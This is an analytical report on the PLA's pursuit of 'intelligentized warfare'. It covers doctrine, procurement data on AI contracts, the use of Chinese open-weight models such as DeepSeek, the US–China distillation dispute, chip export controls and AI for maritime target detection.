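# China's military AI: what it can do, where it is heading, and what that means for arms control

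## What China means by intelligentized warfare and how outsiders study it

"Intelligentized warfare" (智能化战争) is the term China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), use for war in which artificial intelligence and autonomous systems are central. The idea has appeared in the PLA's textbook for senior officers and in its official modernization goals since 2020. It covers software that picks ships out of satellite images, programs that advise commanders, drones that fly in groups, cyber operations and propaganda. Analysts outside China disagree about how much of this the PLA can already do. Their disagreement is hard to settle because the Chinese military is secretive, so they have to rely on textbooks, purchase notices, parades and guarded statements from foreign intelligence agencies.

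### Who commands the PLA, and its goals

The PLA belongs to the Chinese Communist Party and takes its orders from the party's Central Military Commission (CMC), which Xi Jinping chairs. Purges had left only two of the commission's seven seats filled in early November 2026, according to Mann's *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers* (2026). Xi holds one, and General Zhang Shengmin holds the other. Zhang also helps run the military's discipline inspection body, and the party promoted him to its Politburo on 29 October, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026).

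The Central Military Commission (CMC) sets the PLA's top-level strategy, and it has recently tightened its control over the forces that military AI would depend on. According to the US Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), the Pentagon's annual report to Congress, the CMC dissolved the PLA's Strategic Support Force in April 2024. It placed space operations, cyber operations and the running of military networks under three separate forces that report directly to it. The purges have also reached the people who buy weapons. Li Shangfu, who lost his post as defence minister in October 2023, had earlier headed the CMC's equipment department, and the Pentagon thinks he was probably removed over corruption in procurement there.

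China has publicly set the PLA three deadlines. By 2027, the centenary of its founding, the PLA is to "accelerate the integrated development of mechanization, informatization, and intelligentization". By 2035 it is to "basically complete" its modernization, and by 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic, it is to consist of "world-class forces". This wording is vague, and Beijing has not disclosed in detail what the 2027 goal requires. Chinese media have linked the 2027 date to countering US forces in the region and to pressing Taiwan's leaders into talks on Beijing's terms.

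In the summary of its report, the Department of War states without qualification that China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. In the body, it infers this from PLA texts that tie the date to a capability for "strategic decisive victory", which it says "probably" refers to a war over Taiwan with US involvement. Someone who reads only the summary will be more certain than the analysis warrants.

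### From mechanization to intelligentization

Chinese leaders describe the PLA's modernization as moving through three stages. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines mechanization as the adoption of advanced machinery, informatization as the use of networks, information systems and data, and intelligentization as the use of AI and other emerging technologies on top of these. A mechanized navy, for example, has modern ships with missiles. An informatized navy links the ships so that one can fire at a target that another has seen. In an intelligentized navy, software would recognize the target in the radar picture and propose which ship should fire.

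The stages overlap. The 2027 goal calls for progress on all three at once, and Probasco and colleagues describe the PLA's present focus as informatization and intelligentization together. A practical reason for the overlap is that AI of this kind needs large amounts of data, which the networks of the second stage collect and carry.

Chinese military vocabulary changed gradually. According to NIDS (2022), the research institute of Japan's defence ministry, the 2013 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, then published by the PLA's Academy of Military Science, named materials, energy and information as the essential elements of warfare. China's 2019 defence white paper announced that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", in the official English version quoted by the US defence website War on the Rocks. By 2020, the idea was being taught in classrooms.

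In August 2020 China's National Defense University published a revised *Science of Military Strategy*, its core strategy textbook for officers from senior colonel upwards. Joel Wuthnow, who studies the PLA at the US National Defense University, compared it with the 2017 edition in *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook*, an article for China Brief. The editors write in the postscript that they revised the book partly because the form of war was shifting from informatization to intelligentization. A new section in the chapter on war planning describes a "rapid development of military intelligentization", and most of the chapters on individual services now list intelligentization as a requirement. For example, the 2017 navy chapter covered mechanized and informatized equipment, and the 2020 version adds a call for research on "intelligentized equipment".

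Analysts disagree about how much the book changes. Mayer's *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (2025) calls it a "decisive doctrinal turn" that makes intelligentized warfare the dominant model of future conflict. Wuthnow, writing in China Brief, finds new detail but no fundamental rethinking of Chinese strategy, and he considers the book teaching material rather than doctrine in the strict sense. The text supports Wuthnow's reading, since its new section still refers to "informationized local wars" whose intelligentized features are becoming more apparent. On this account, AI is changing the kind of war the PLA already prepares for, and a wholly new kind has not yet arrived.

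The CMC issues the PLA's binding documents. It keeps its "military strategic guidelines" secret; it revised them in 2019 and, the Department of War believes, probably began doing so again in late 2022. In November 2020 it also issued a trial *Joint Operations Outline*, the top document of the first new generation of operational doctrine since 1999. The textbook is not binding, but it is valuable to outsiders because it probably draws on the secret guidelines.

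The newest official text is the outline of China's 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, which the government released in March 2026. Nishanth P (2026), in *China's new five-year plan reinforces PLA shift to 'intelligentised' warfare*, finds that the plan prioritizes AI, unmanned systems and networks. Tang, in *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*, writes that it is the first five-year plan under Xi to mention unmanned and intelligent warfare, the development of data resources and an intelligentized military system.

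### System destruction and multi-domain precision warfare

Two operating concepts explain what the PLA wants AI for. The older one is system destruction warfare, which the Pentagon considers the likely main theory behind the Chinese way of war. It holds that a modern force is a system whose parts depend on one another, so an attacker can paralyse the whole by striking the few parts that hold it together, chiefly sensors, communication networks and command posts. Against an American carrier group east of Taiwan, for example, the PLA could shoot down the group's radar aircraft, jam its satellite links and hit the headquarters that directs it, rather than try to sink its ships one by one. The ships would still be afloat and armed, but each crew would know little beyond what its own ship's radar detected.

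Multi-domain precision warfare, which PLA writers began to discuss in 2021 as their "core operational concept", is meant to help commanders choose which parts of an enemy force to target in system destruction warfare. The Department of War describes a single network joining the PLA's sensors and command systems. The PLA would use this network, along with AI and large data sets, to identify weak points in the US force and then combine forces from every domain (land, sea, air, space and cyber) against them. For example, software might compare months of flight tracks, satellite images and radio intercepts and find that a US carrier's aircraft depend on a handful of tankers from one island airfield. The PLA could then time a missile strike on the runway to coincide with a cyberattack on the base's fuel system.

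The method is still largely a plan. The Pentagon describes warfare "as envisioned" and expects the PLA to work out the subordinate concepts through simulations, war games and exercises. The approach also has a weakness, because a force that relies on one large network gives its opponent a system to destroy. According to the analysis in War on the Rocks, the PLA aims to immobilize the adversary's system while defending its own, and hopes to gain an advantage by adapting faster than the other side.

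### The decision cycle and the human in it

Speed of this sort has a standard description, which the US Air Force colonel John Boyd devised: observe, orient, decide, act, or the "OODA loop". Two opponents go through the same four steps again and again, and the one who completes them sooner forces the other to react to a situation that has already changed. AI can enter at every step:

- **Observe.** Software searches images, radar returns and radio signals for objects of interest, such as a ship's wake in a satellite photograph.
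- **Orient.** Data fusion combines the readings of several sensors into one estimate of what the object is and where it is heading.
- **Decide.** A decision support system predicts what the enemy may do, or proposes and compares options, and a commander chooses.
- **Act.** Software guides a missile in its last seconds of flight, or divides a task among a group of drones.

Probasco and colleagues conclude that the PLA, like the US military, is experimenting with AI both to speed up this cycle and to improve its results. The two aims can conflict. If the software mistakes a merchant ship for a destroyer at the first step, a faster cycle leaves less time for anyone to notice the error before the weapon fires.

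Much therefore depends on a person's role in the cycle. With a human *in* the loop, the machine can find and propose a target but cannot attack until a person authorizes it. With a human *on* the loop, the machine attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human *out of* the loop, nobody can intervene once the weapon is active. An autonomous weapon, usually defined as one that selects and attacks targets without further human action after activation, fits either of the last two descriptions.

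These labels describe the human's position but not the quality of the control. An officer who has five seconds to approve a target that a program has chosen, and no way to check it, is formally in the loop. A change of settings may also switch a weapon from one mode to another, and an outside observer would not see it. This is one reason governments can all endorse "human control" and mean different things by it.

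### What the evidence can and cannot prove

Open sources are not enough to measure accurately how far the PLA has integrated AI into its forces. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, attributes this to a lack of systematic and reliable information. Researchers must rely on partial evidence, and the kind they use matters a great deal.

Textbooks, white papers and articles in the *PLA Daily*, the military's newspaper, are good evidence of what officers learn and what their leaders want, but poor evidence of what units can do. NIDS found a growing expectation inside the PLA that intelligentized warfare would bring an advantage in future wars, but these sources can establish only that the expectation exists. They are more informative when they are unflattering. In 2019 the *PLA Daily* admitted that civilian firms' entry into military programmes was slow or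 even stalling in some regions, and an official newspaper has little reason to invent such a failure. Tang also argues that when successive five-year plans call for the same reforms, the earlier efforts presumably fell short. That is plausible, but Tang concedes that all such plans carry unfinished goals forward, so repetition alone does not show that a policy failed.

Procurement notices are more concrete. A request for proposal (RFP), in which a PLA unit invites suppliers to bid, shows that the unit wanted something and intended to pay for it. Probasco and colleagues studied more than 9,000 AI-related notices from 2023 and 2024, including one for a system to control over 80 aircraft at once across more than 200 miles. The notice does not prove that a supplier built the system or that it worked. Most of the budgets were small and the deadlines short, often three to six months, which suggests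 the projects were experiments. The collection contains no classified purchases or major weapons, so it may well be missing the most advanced projects. It is also hard to check, because the notices have since gone offline and the researchers left out references to individual documents due to their sensitivity, though they invited readers to write to them.

Arms shows and parades at least prove that an object exists. When China unveiled two long-range radars in November 2024, observers learned their names and what they looked like, but not how many were in service, what their range was under jamming or how good their software was. Autonomy is especially hard to judge at these events because a drone that steers itself looks the same as one under remote control. In Euronews' *AI is the key to global power status* (2026), experts say the true extent of China's military AI remains unclear despite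 public displays of drones and "robot dogs".

Exercises give more direct evidence of how the PLA performs. During the two JOINT SWORD exercises around Taiwan in 2024, foreign militaries could watch which ships and aircraft took part and how they moved together, and the Department of War saw improved joint command, including the integration of coast guard vessels. But the PLA chooses the time and the task, and it faces no enemy fire. Outsiders also cannot see whether a program or a staff officer drew up the plan. The PLA has not fought in decades, so there is no recent combat record to compare with the exercises.

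Intelligence reports can draw on secret material that scholars cannot see, so scholars cannot check them. Much of their meaning depends on hedging words. US intelligence analysts conventionally use "probably" for odds of roughly 55 to 80 per cent and "almost certainly" for 95 per cent or more. When the Pentagon writes that the PLA is "almost certainly" working to add AI to its war games, it is nearly sure that the PLA is trying, but it makes no claim about whether the PLA has succeeded. Even simple counts need care. According to the 2025 report, China had more than 359 intelligence and surveillance satellites in January 2024, made 67 launches during that year, and then had a total of more than 500. The first two figures add up to 426. The categories may differ, but the report does not explain the difference. The Pentagon also sends the report to Congress, which sets its budget, and this is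 some reason for caution about the report's worst cases.

A claim deserves more trust when different kinds of evidence support it, for instance when a unit requests a system, a manufacturer exhibits it and troops later use it in an exercise. For AI in command, Nouwens also suggests looking at how well Chinese civilian organizations do with comparable decision-making software, since their progress could be a rough proxy for the PLA's.

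### Arms control, confidence-building and strategic stability

Arms control means agreed limits on weapons or their use, usually with some way of checking that the parties comply. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be an example. A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step to reduce misunderstanding, such as a hotline or advance notice of a missile test, and does not limit any weapon. The US and Chinese militaries already have several, including a defence telephone link and regular talks on safety at sea. In June 2024 they also held the first meeting of a working group on translating key terms. Such measures are easier to agree on than arms control, but they are also easier to abandon. In November 2024 the PLA turned down a meeting with the US defence secretary, and the Department of War suspects that Beijing uses military contacts to reward or punish American behaviour.

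Translation matters most for the phrase "strategic stability". In Western usage, it has a fairly narrow meaning, which is that no nuclear power has a strong reason to strike first in a crisis or to build more weapons out of fear of falling behind. Chinese officials use it more broadly. In a 2016 joint statement, China and Russia argued that the nuclear definition was too narrow and that stability also required political restraint, including restraint in expanding military alliances. An American negotiator who proposes talks on strategic stability may want to discuss warhead numbers and launch notifications, while Chinese negotiators may respond by raising missile defence and US alliances in Asia.

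The two meanings also lead to opposite judgements of China's nuclear build-up. PLA writers regard China as the weaker side and treat a larger nuclear force as "strategic counterbalance", a way to offset American advantages and so restore stability. Washington judges stability by whether either side has cause to fear a first strike or an arms race, so the build-up looks like a threat to it.

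## Where the PLA gets its AI: suppliers, models and chips

In January 2024 the PLA awarded Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an about $167,000 to develop a "Multimodal Human-Machine Integrated Intelligent Decision Control System". In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) list it among 2,857 AI-related awards they collected for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The amount is close to the average for a research institution, and the award is a good example of how far an outsider can trace a PLA purchase.

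The process starts when a unit posts a request for proposal (RFP) on the PLA's procurement website, which carries around 25,000 new notices a day, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*. Suppliers bid and the unit chooses one. An award notice then names the winner and the strongest of the losing bidders, and usually gives the price. The winner often has three to six months to deliver, which is enough time for a prototype. The unit can test the prototype and then drop it, send it back for changes or buy it in quantity.

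The public record normally stops before this last stage. McFaul and colleagues note that a firm that does well on a public contract may gain access to invitation-only or single-supplier contracts, which the PLA does not publish. The public record would therefore look the same whether the Xi'an system failed its tests or the PLA adopted it through an unpublished follow-up order.

The PLA also gets AI from universities. In January 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published a study of AI that could direct weapons in automated "kill webs" during combat at sea. According to OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*, the PLA announced six days later that it had given the university a contract to build such a system. The bidding was presumably under way before the study came out, since six days is too short for the study to have prompted the contract.

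### What CSET counted

CSET has built two collections from this paperwork, both covering 2023 and 2024. One contains the more than 9,000 RFPs that Probasco and colleagues studied, which show what units wanted. The other contains 2,857 award notices, which show who won the contracts. For both, the researchers searched a much larger body of documents by keyword, used language models to pick out the ones about AI or autonomy, and checked part of the results by hand. They used a broad definition of AI-related work, which could include a virtual reality platform or a logistics system as well as a program for recognizing targets.

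The RFP collection lacks classified purchases and major weapons. It may also overstate how open Chinese defence procurement is to newcomers, because the PLA published the notices partly to attract firms that had never worked for it. The two totals do not show that two-thirds of the requests failed, because CSET counted requests and awards separately and a set of award notices from the first four months of 2023 is missing.

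The 2,090 award notices that give a price total $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each, which is modest beside China's military spending of several hundred billion dollars a year. The number of awards rose from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of about 20 per cent, although the study reports 16 per cent. The value of the awards rose by 12.5 per cent.

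### Why private firms and state firms both appear to lead

At least one of these contracts went to each of 1,560 organizations. McFaul and colleagues looked closely at the 338 that won two or more, and sorted them into state-owned enterprises, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that do not describe themselves as state-owned. Nontraditional vendors made up 243 of the 338. But eleven of the fifteen organizations with the most contracts were state-owned enterprises or research institutions tied to the defence sector.

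| Type of supplier | Contracts won | Total known value | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nontraditional vendors | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Research institutions | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| State-owned enterprises | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |

The table covers only the 338 repeat winners. The figure of about 410 is an estimate based on the study's averages and its share of unpriced contracts. Private firms are the most numerous winners, so they also won the most contracts, though they averaged only about three each. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state-owned maker of radars and command systems, won 90. State firms received more than 60 per cent of the known spending on these three groups because their average contract was over four times as large.

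The private share is somewhat uncertain and could be higher or lower, because CSET did not classify the more than 1,200 organizations that won only one contract each. "Nontraditional" is also a loose label. The most successful nontraditional vendor, iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts, including one for speech processing and translation. Until 2021 it was a subsidiary of iFlytek, a voice recognition company that helped build surveillance systems in Xinjiang and Tibet. That year, a group that included iFlytek executives took ownership of it. McFaul and colleagues expect that many of the other nontraditional vendors have informal or hidden ties to the state.

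### Military-civil fusion in practice

The PLA opened to civilian suppliers under military-civil fusion, the party's policy of drawing on civilian firms, universities and technology for military ends. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping had instead encouraged arms makers to produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced the present policy in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it central to defence planning. Officials now use the term less often in public, but the aims have not changed.

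CSET's *Harnessed Lightning*, a study of 343 AI-related contracts from 2020, found that most of the PLA's suppliers of AI equipment were already private technology companies. It also found that military-civil fusion was helping the PLA buy commercial products off the shelf, including some from abroad. The contracts showed interest in undersea vehicles and in jamming American sensors. The 2020 sample is much smaller than the later one and CSET selected it differently, so the two cannot be used to calculate a growth rate.

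The newer data suggest that private bidders compete on fairly even terms for this kind of work. Nontraditional vendors won 61 per cent of the contracts they bid for, and state-owned enterprises won 63 per cent. Both rates are probably too high, because award notices list only the three most competitive bids. The data also cover small public contracts, so they cannot show whether a private firm could win the order for a new missile.

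An employee of a leading Chinese technology company complained that the military's strict cost control and long procurement cycles make it difficult to pay for long-term research, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's summary of an August 2026 South China Morning Post report. Long procurement cycles are compatible with the short deadlines in the RFPs, because a firm may wait a long time for a decision and then have a few months to build what it promised.

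### How a commercial language model reaches a PLA unit

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, publishes the weights of its models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines, and the developer cannot see or stop what they do with it. Alibaba does the same with its Qwen models, Moonshot AI with Kimi, and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) with GLM.

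A PLA unit that wants such a model usually hires an integrator, a firm that supplies the servers, installs the model, connects it to the unit's documents or sensor data and adapts it to the task. The system can then run on a network with no internet connection. In May 2026, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), the military invited comments on a project that would require DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models to run on such a network.

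PLA units have requested Chinese AI models since at least October 2024, when one sought Zhipu's models for an office network. In August 2025, another asked for a DeepSeek system that could translate, extract information, answer questions, draft documents and analyse flight paths. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* also describes requests to use DeepSeek for cyber training, propaganda and controlling groups of unmanned vehicles.

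There is less evidence of use. FDD's *China's Military Reportedly Deploys DeepSeek AI for Non-Combat Duties* (2025) cites a March 2025 South China Morning Post report that the PLA had begun using DeepSeek in non-combat roles. A senior engineer at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, who helped develop the J-15 and J-35 fighters, has publicly confirmed that his team uses DeepSeek for research. CTech's *China's next-generation weapons* describes a DeepSeek-powered troop-support vehicle that state-owned Norinco has unveiled, but a product launch does not show that the army has adopted it. Two US House committees examined many of the purchase notices in 2026 and did not identify a live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek.

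PLA researchers disagree about how useful these models are. Some at the National University of Defense Technology say DeepSeek's models reason well on less advanced Chinese chips, which would suit drones and other low-power platforms. Researchers at the Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy say that R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, is too large for small platforms, and that V3, which they consider more compact, sometimes proposes overly aggressive target assignments. Their size comparison is wrong, because DeepSeek built R1 from V3 and the two are the same size. Some of this literature is therefore more useful for learning what PLA writers hope for than how the models perform.

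The main case in *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026), an article for The Diplomat by policy analyst Charles Sun, is Shanxi 100 Trust, a private firm with 266 employees and clearance for classified projects. Jamestown found that the firm had won one of the largest PLA contracts connected with DeepSeek. Its defence work, worth tens of millions of renminbi, is in AI hardware, and its machines run mainly on Huawei's Kunpeng processors and Ascend AI chips. In February 2026 the PLA banned the firm from military procurement for a year for submitting falsified bidding materials.

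According to Sun, firms like this win because they can install a free model quickly and because US export controls have left them dependent on computing power that the state controls. Fast purchasing also rewards firms that exaggerate, so the number of contracts is a poor measure of capability. The 100 Trust case supports this warning, but it is only one case. The data do not fully support Sun's broader claim that private firms, rather than the state's defence industry, do most of the delivering. That claim relies on the number of winning firms in the CSET study, but among repeat winners in that study, state firms received most of the known money. Jamestown found that private companies won most of the contracts for DeepSeek tools, but it counted dozens of documents that named DeepSeek, whereas Sun writes of hundreds.

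A request for DeepSeek also does not show that the company helped the military, because the weights are free to download. There is some evidence of direct contact in Zhipu's case. The House committees reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence bureau visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had only "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the two, and did not say what the visitors discussed.

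### How far Chinese models trail American ones

In late 2026 the best Chinese models were some months behind the best American ones. In *Two Loops*, Luong (2026) told a US congressional commission in March that Chinese companies had narrowed the gap despite having far less computing power. By then developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models, giving Chinese companies many outside improvements to learn from.

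The lag depends on the task, and it may matter least in cyber operations. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China wrote that the assumption of a safe six-month American lead "no longer holds" in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity. They cited a US developer's finding that Zhipu's newest model could build complete exploits (working tools for breaking into software) about as well as the American model Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview's maker had considered it too dangerous for general release.

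A Chinese model that matches a five-month-old American one is still about five months behind, so this example hardly changes the usual estimate. But far more people can now use the capability. Access to Mythos Preview was limited, whereas anyone, including a PLA unit, can download Zhipu's model and strip out its safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The committees wanted restrictions on Chinese models and the developer competes with Zhipu, but the US standards agency NIST also judged the model the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks.

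The PLA does not always use the newest model. A unit has to choose a model, hire an integrator and test the result on a closed network, so the model its staff use may be a year or more older than the developer's current public version.

### The dispute over distillation

One explanation for the narrow gap is distillation. A developer sends many questions to a strong model, collects the answers, preferably with the reasoning steps, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This saves computing power because the stronger model's developer has already done the compute-intensive training.

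In September 2026 the US government accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The accusation appears in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but say these companies extracted billions of tokens, or fragments of text, in breach of the model owners' terms, hid their locations using proxy services called "transfer stations", and made the practice the core of their development. The agencies believe the Chinese government probably knew.

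China rejects this. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique and said some US companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The ministry also accused Washington of protecting a monopoly in computing power. In *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, Chan (2026) reported for the Associated Press that foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance". Moonshot had already denied in July that it built its Kimi K3 model by distillation.

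Beijing's strongest point is that the technique is ordinary, which the agencies concede. But the commerce ministry did not respond to the charge that companies used proxies to get round American restrictions. The US account also has a problem with dates. The agencies say DeepSeek drew on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after the first versions of R1 and V3 appeared. The agencies may have later versions in mind, but they don't mention any in that passage.

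Military researchers have also used American models. Reuters' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) covers more than 80 papers and patents. In one example, researchers from PLA Unit 96941, an intelligence and cyber unit, had GPT-3.5 summarize software code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run inside military networks. Other papers describe shrinking an image-recognition model to fit on a drone. Reuters mentions no American model in describing that work, so the total can't be taken as a count of cases in which the PLA copied one.

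Distillation may become harder. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April 2026 that the abilities of distilled models might not last as American companies got better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). But Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) found Chinese institutions using more sophisticated methods in November, and concluded that the spread of these methods could weaken US controls on chips.

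### What the chip controls restrict

Modern AI runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell the most powerful ones to China, and it has also restricted the machines that make advanced chips. The licence requirement covers Nvidia's A100 and H100, so Nvidia designed weaker chips for China, including the H20. The United States also has a blacklist, the Entity List, that restricts exports to named organizations, but the vast majority of the private firms in CSET's award data are not under US sanctions.

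Chinese buyers can get around the export controls in several ways. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) describes smuggling extensive enough to undermine the controls. Some buyers get the chips inside complete servers. Reuters reported in March 2026, in an article listed by the Hoover Institution, that universities with military links had bought Super Micro servers containing restricted chips. Others rent computing power. In July 2024 a PLA unit sought 10 million core hours on a supercomputer, roughly what a thousand processor cores provide in 14 months, and required the supplier to offer Nvidia V100 or A100 chips. Buyers can also use Huawei's chips or settle for smaller models.

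The United States has meanwhile loosened its export controls. In December 2025 the Trump administration opened a way to license sales to China of the H200, a chip more powerful than the H100. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began judging applications case by case instead of presuming refusal, with conditions that included independent testing and a cap on volume. Deliveries did not follow immediately. In late February Nvidia told investors that Washington had approved small quantities for Chinese customers but that it had not yet earned any revenue from them. By then Beijing had issued guidance intended to limit Chinese AI companies' use of foreign chips.

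McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for proposals from 2023 to 2026 that asked for advanced US-designed chips, so some PLA units clearly want them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips and does not need them. The researchers cannot tell from the requests how many chips arrived, and they say they cannot estimate the scale of use. Many other notices require Chinese technology.

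### Whether the controls slow the PLA

Most of the computing power in AI goes into training large models and serving millions of users. A military unit that runs an existing model for its own staff needs far less. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 Nvidia chips. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s to model how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors, using a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a smaller Qwen model. At two bytes per parameter, the DeepSeek model takes up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on two 80-gigabyte H100s. Sixteen chips fit into two servers, and export controls are unlikely to stop every purchase of that size. Target-recognition software that runs on board a drone needs even less computing power.

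McFaul and Bresnick have a better argument for the controls. Civilian companies make China's most capable models and the PLA adopts those models, so anything that slows the companies should eventually slow the PLA. There is some evidence that a shortage of good chips holds the companies back. When DeepSeek turned to Huawei's Ascend chips, it reportedly ran into unstable performance, slow connections between chips and limitations in Huawei's software, according to USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026).

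How much this delay matters depends on the task. A model from last year can translate intercepted messages or draft reports well enough. PLA researchers were still publishing work with GPT-3.5 in 2025, more than two years after its release. In cyber operations a few months can matter more, because a newer model may find a flaw in a widely used program before defenders do.

Sun argues that the controls are also counterproductive because they push private firms towards Huawei's chips and give those firms a reason to prove their loyalty through military work. This is plausible, and 100 Trust does advertise its Chinese components. But China made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal in 2015, seven years before the main controls, and the PLA has its own security reasons to avoid American hardware. The controls have probably sped up a change that Beijing already wanted. For now, Huawei's chips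 are good enough for many of the systems that PLA units have requested, but the companies that train China's best models still have trouble with the chips.

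## Finding ships, submarines and satellites

In a war over Taiwan, most American forces would arrive by sea and air, and the PLA would have to find their ships and submarines before it could stop them. Carriers could launch aircraft from hundreds of kilometres out in the Philippine Sea, while attack submarines could come much closer and sink the ships carrying the invasion force. The PLA can target an airfield using a year-old photograph, but a ship's position is out of date within minutes, and a submerged submarine may never appear in a photograph.

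Submarines are harder to find. Horowitz (2026) told a US congressional commission in March that the United States and its allies have long had the advantage in undersea warfare, and that China's reliance on imported energy makes it vulnerable at sea. The PLA's purchase notices reflect concern about this. Probasco and colleagues found many requests for proposals to detect submarines, and they note that American submarines are generally harder to detect than Chinese ones.

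### The missiles that would use the tracks

At least four types of Chinese ballistic missile have an anti-ship version. *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report* (Erickson, 2025) lists the medium-range DF-17 and DF-21, the intermediate-range DF-26, and the DF-27. The Pentagon says the DF-27 has the longest range of the four, at 5,000 to 8,000 kilometres. At 8,000 kilometres, it could reach Hawaii, Alaska and part of the continental United States.

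In the summary of the same report, the Department of War gives a lower figure, writing that PLA strikes could reach 1,500 to 2,000 nautical miles (about 2,800 to 3,700 kilometres) from China. This figure may describe the strikes that the PLA could carry out in large numbers, since the department goes on to discuss their effect "in sufficient volume". The department also writes that the PLA practised strikes on sea targets in 2024.

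A long-range missile needs a recent report of a ship's position to have much chance of hitting it. A carrier moving at 30 knots covers about 28 kilometres in half an hour, so by then it could be anywhere in a circle of roughly 2,400 square kilometres. The missile's own sensor can search only part of that area in the last moments of flight. To use the DF-27 against ships near Hawaii, the PLA would need sensors that can find and follow them there, and the missile's published range is not evidence that the PLA has such sensors.

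### From a faint signal to a strike

Suppose an American destroyer is sailing east of Taiwan with its transponder off. The PLA first has to collect data on that stretch of sea. Satellites can take ordinary photographs or use synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image from radar echoes and works at night and through cloud. Other receivers can detect the ship's radio and radar signals. The RFPs cover all of these sources, as well as infrared and magnetic data. Some would add images from civilian and foreign-owned satellites.

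In a satellite image, a destroyer may be only a few bright pixels among reflections from the waves. PLA units therefore asked for AI that strengthens weak or degraded signals and removes background clutter. A classifier (software that sorts objects into categories) then labels the pixels as a destroyer, a tanker or nothing. One unit asked for an "optical convolutional neural network target recognition classifier", a type of program engineers commonly use to sort images.

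A single sensor can seldom confirm a detection, so the PLA also wants software that combines readings from several. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) explains the trade-off between two ways of doing this in submarine hunting. In the first, each sensor processes its own readings and reports any detection with its position, time and margin of error. This requires little communication, but it discards faint signals that might have revealed a target when combined with readings from other sensors. In the second, the sensors send their raw data to a central computer. This finds weaker targets but depends on a much larger flow of data, which an enemy can jam.

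The software must then combine successive reports into a track, a running estimate of the destroyer's position and heading. The margin of error grows between reports. When a new report arrives, the software must also determine whether it belongs to the destroyer or to a nearby fishing boat, and a mistake can make the track follow the boat instead.

The track is then passed to a weapon. One RFP described a "collaborative tactical cloud" with fast, reliable links for reconnaissance and supporting fire, and others sought software to help missiles distinguish a target from its surroundings. A few units wanted tools to assess whether a strike had worked, including one that would measure structural damage in panoramic images from drones.

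Probasco and colleagues judge that most of the targeting RFPs concern finding, identifying and tracking targets, and only a few concern damage assessment. They give no count because many RFPs cover several tasks or have too little detail to classify. The PLA may also be buying software for the later steps of targeting elsewhere. Missile guidance software is likely to belong to a major weapons programme, and the public RFPs don't cover those programmes.

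### What the PLA asked for at sea

A notable number of the sensing RFPs deal with the sea. Most are meant to establish normal conditions so that software can detect anything unusual. Several units wanted to chart routine traffic using the Automatic Identification System, through which most vessels broadcast their position, course and speed by radio. A program with a good record of normal traffic can flag a ship that leaves its usual lane or appears on radar without broadcasting. Other RFPs were for forecasts of tides, currents, waves and fog.

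Much of this has peaceful uses, and navies need to know the tides in peacetime too. Probasco and colleagues say it is difficult, perhaps impossible, to tell whether a particular maritime request is for research, safety or combat. They assume a military or security purpose because the PLA is the buyer. That assumption is reasonable for the collection as a whole, but the buyer's identity is weak evidence of the purpose of any single notice.

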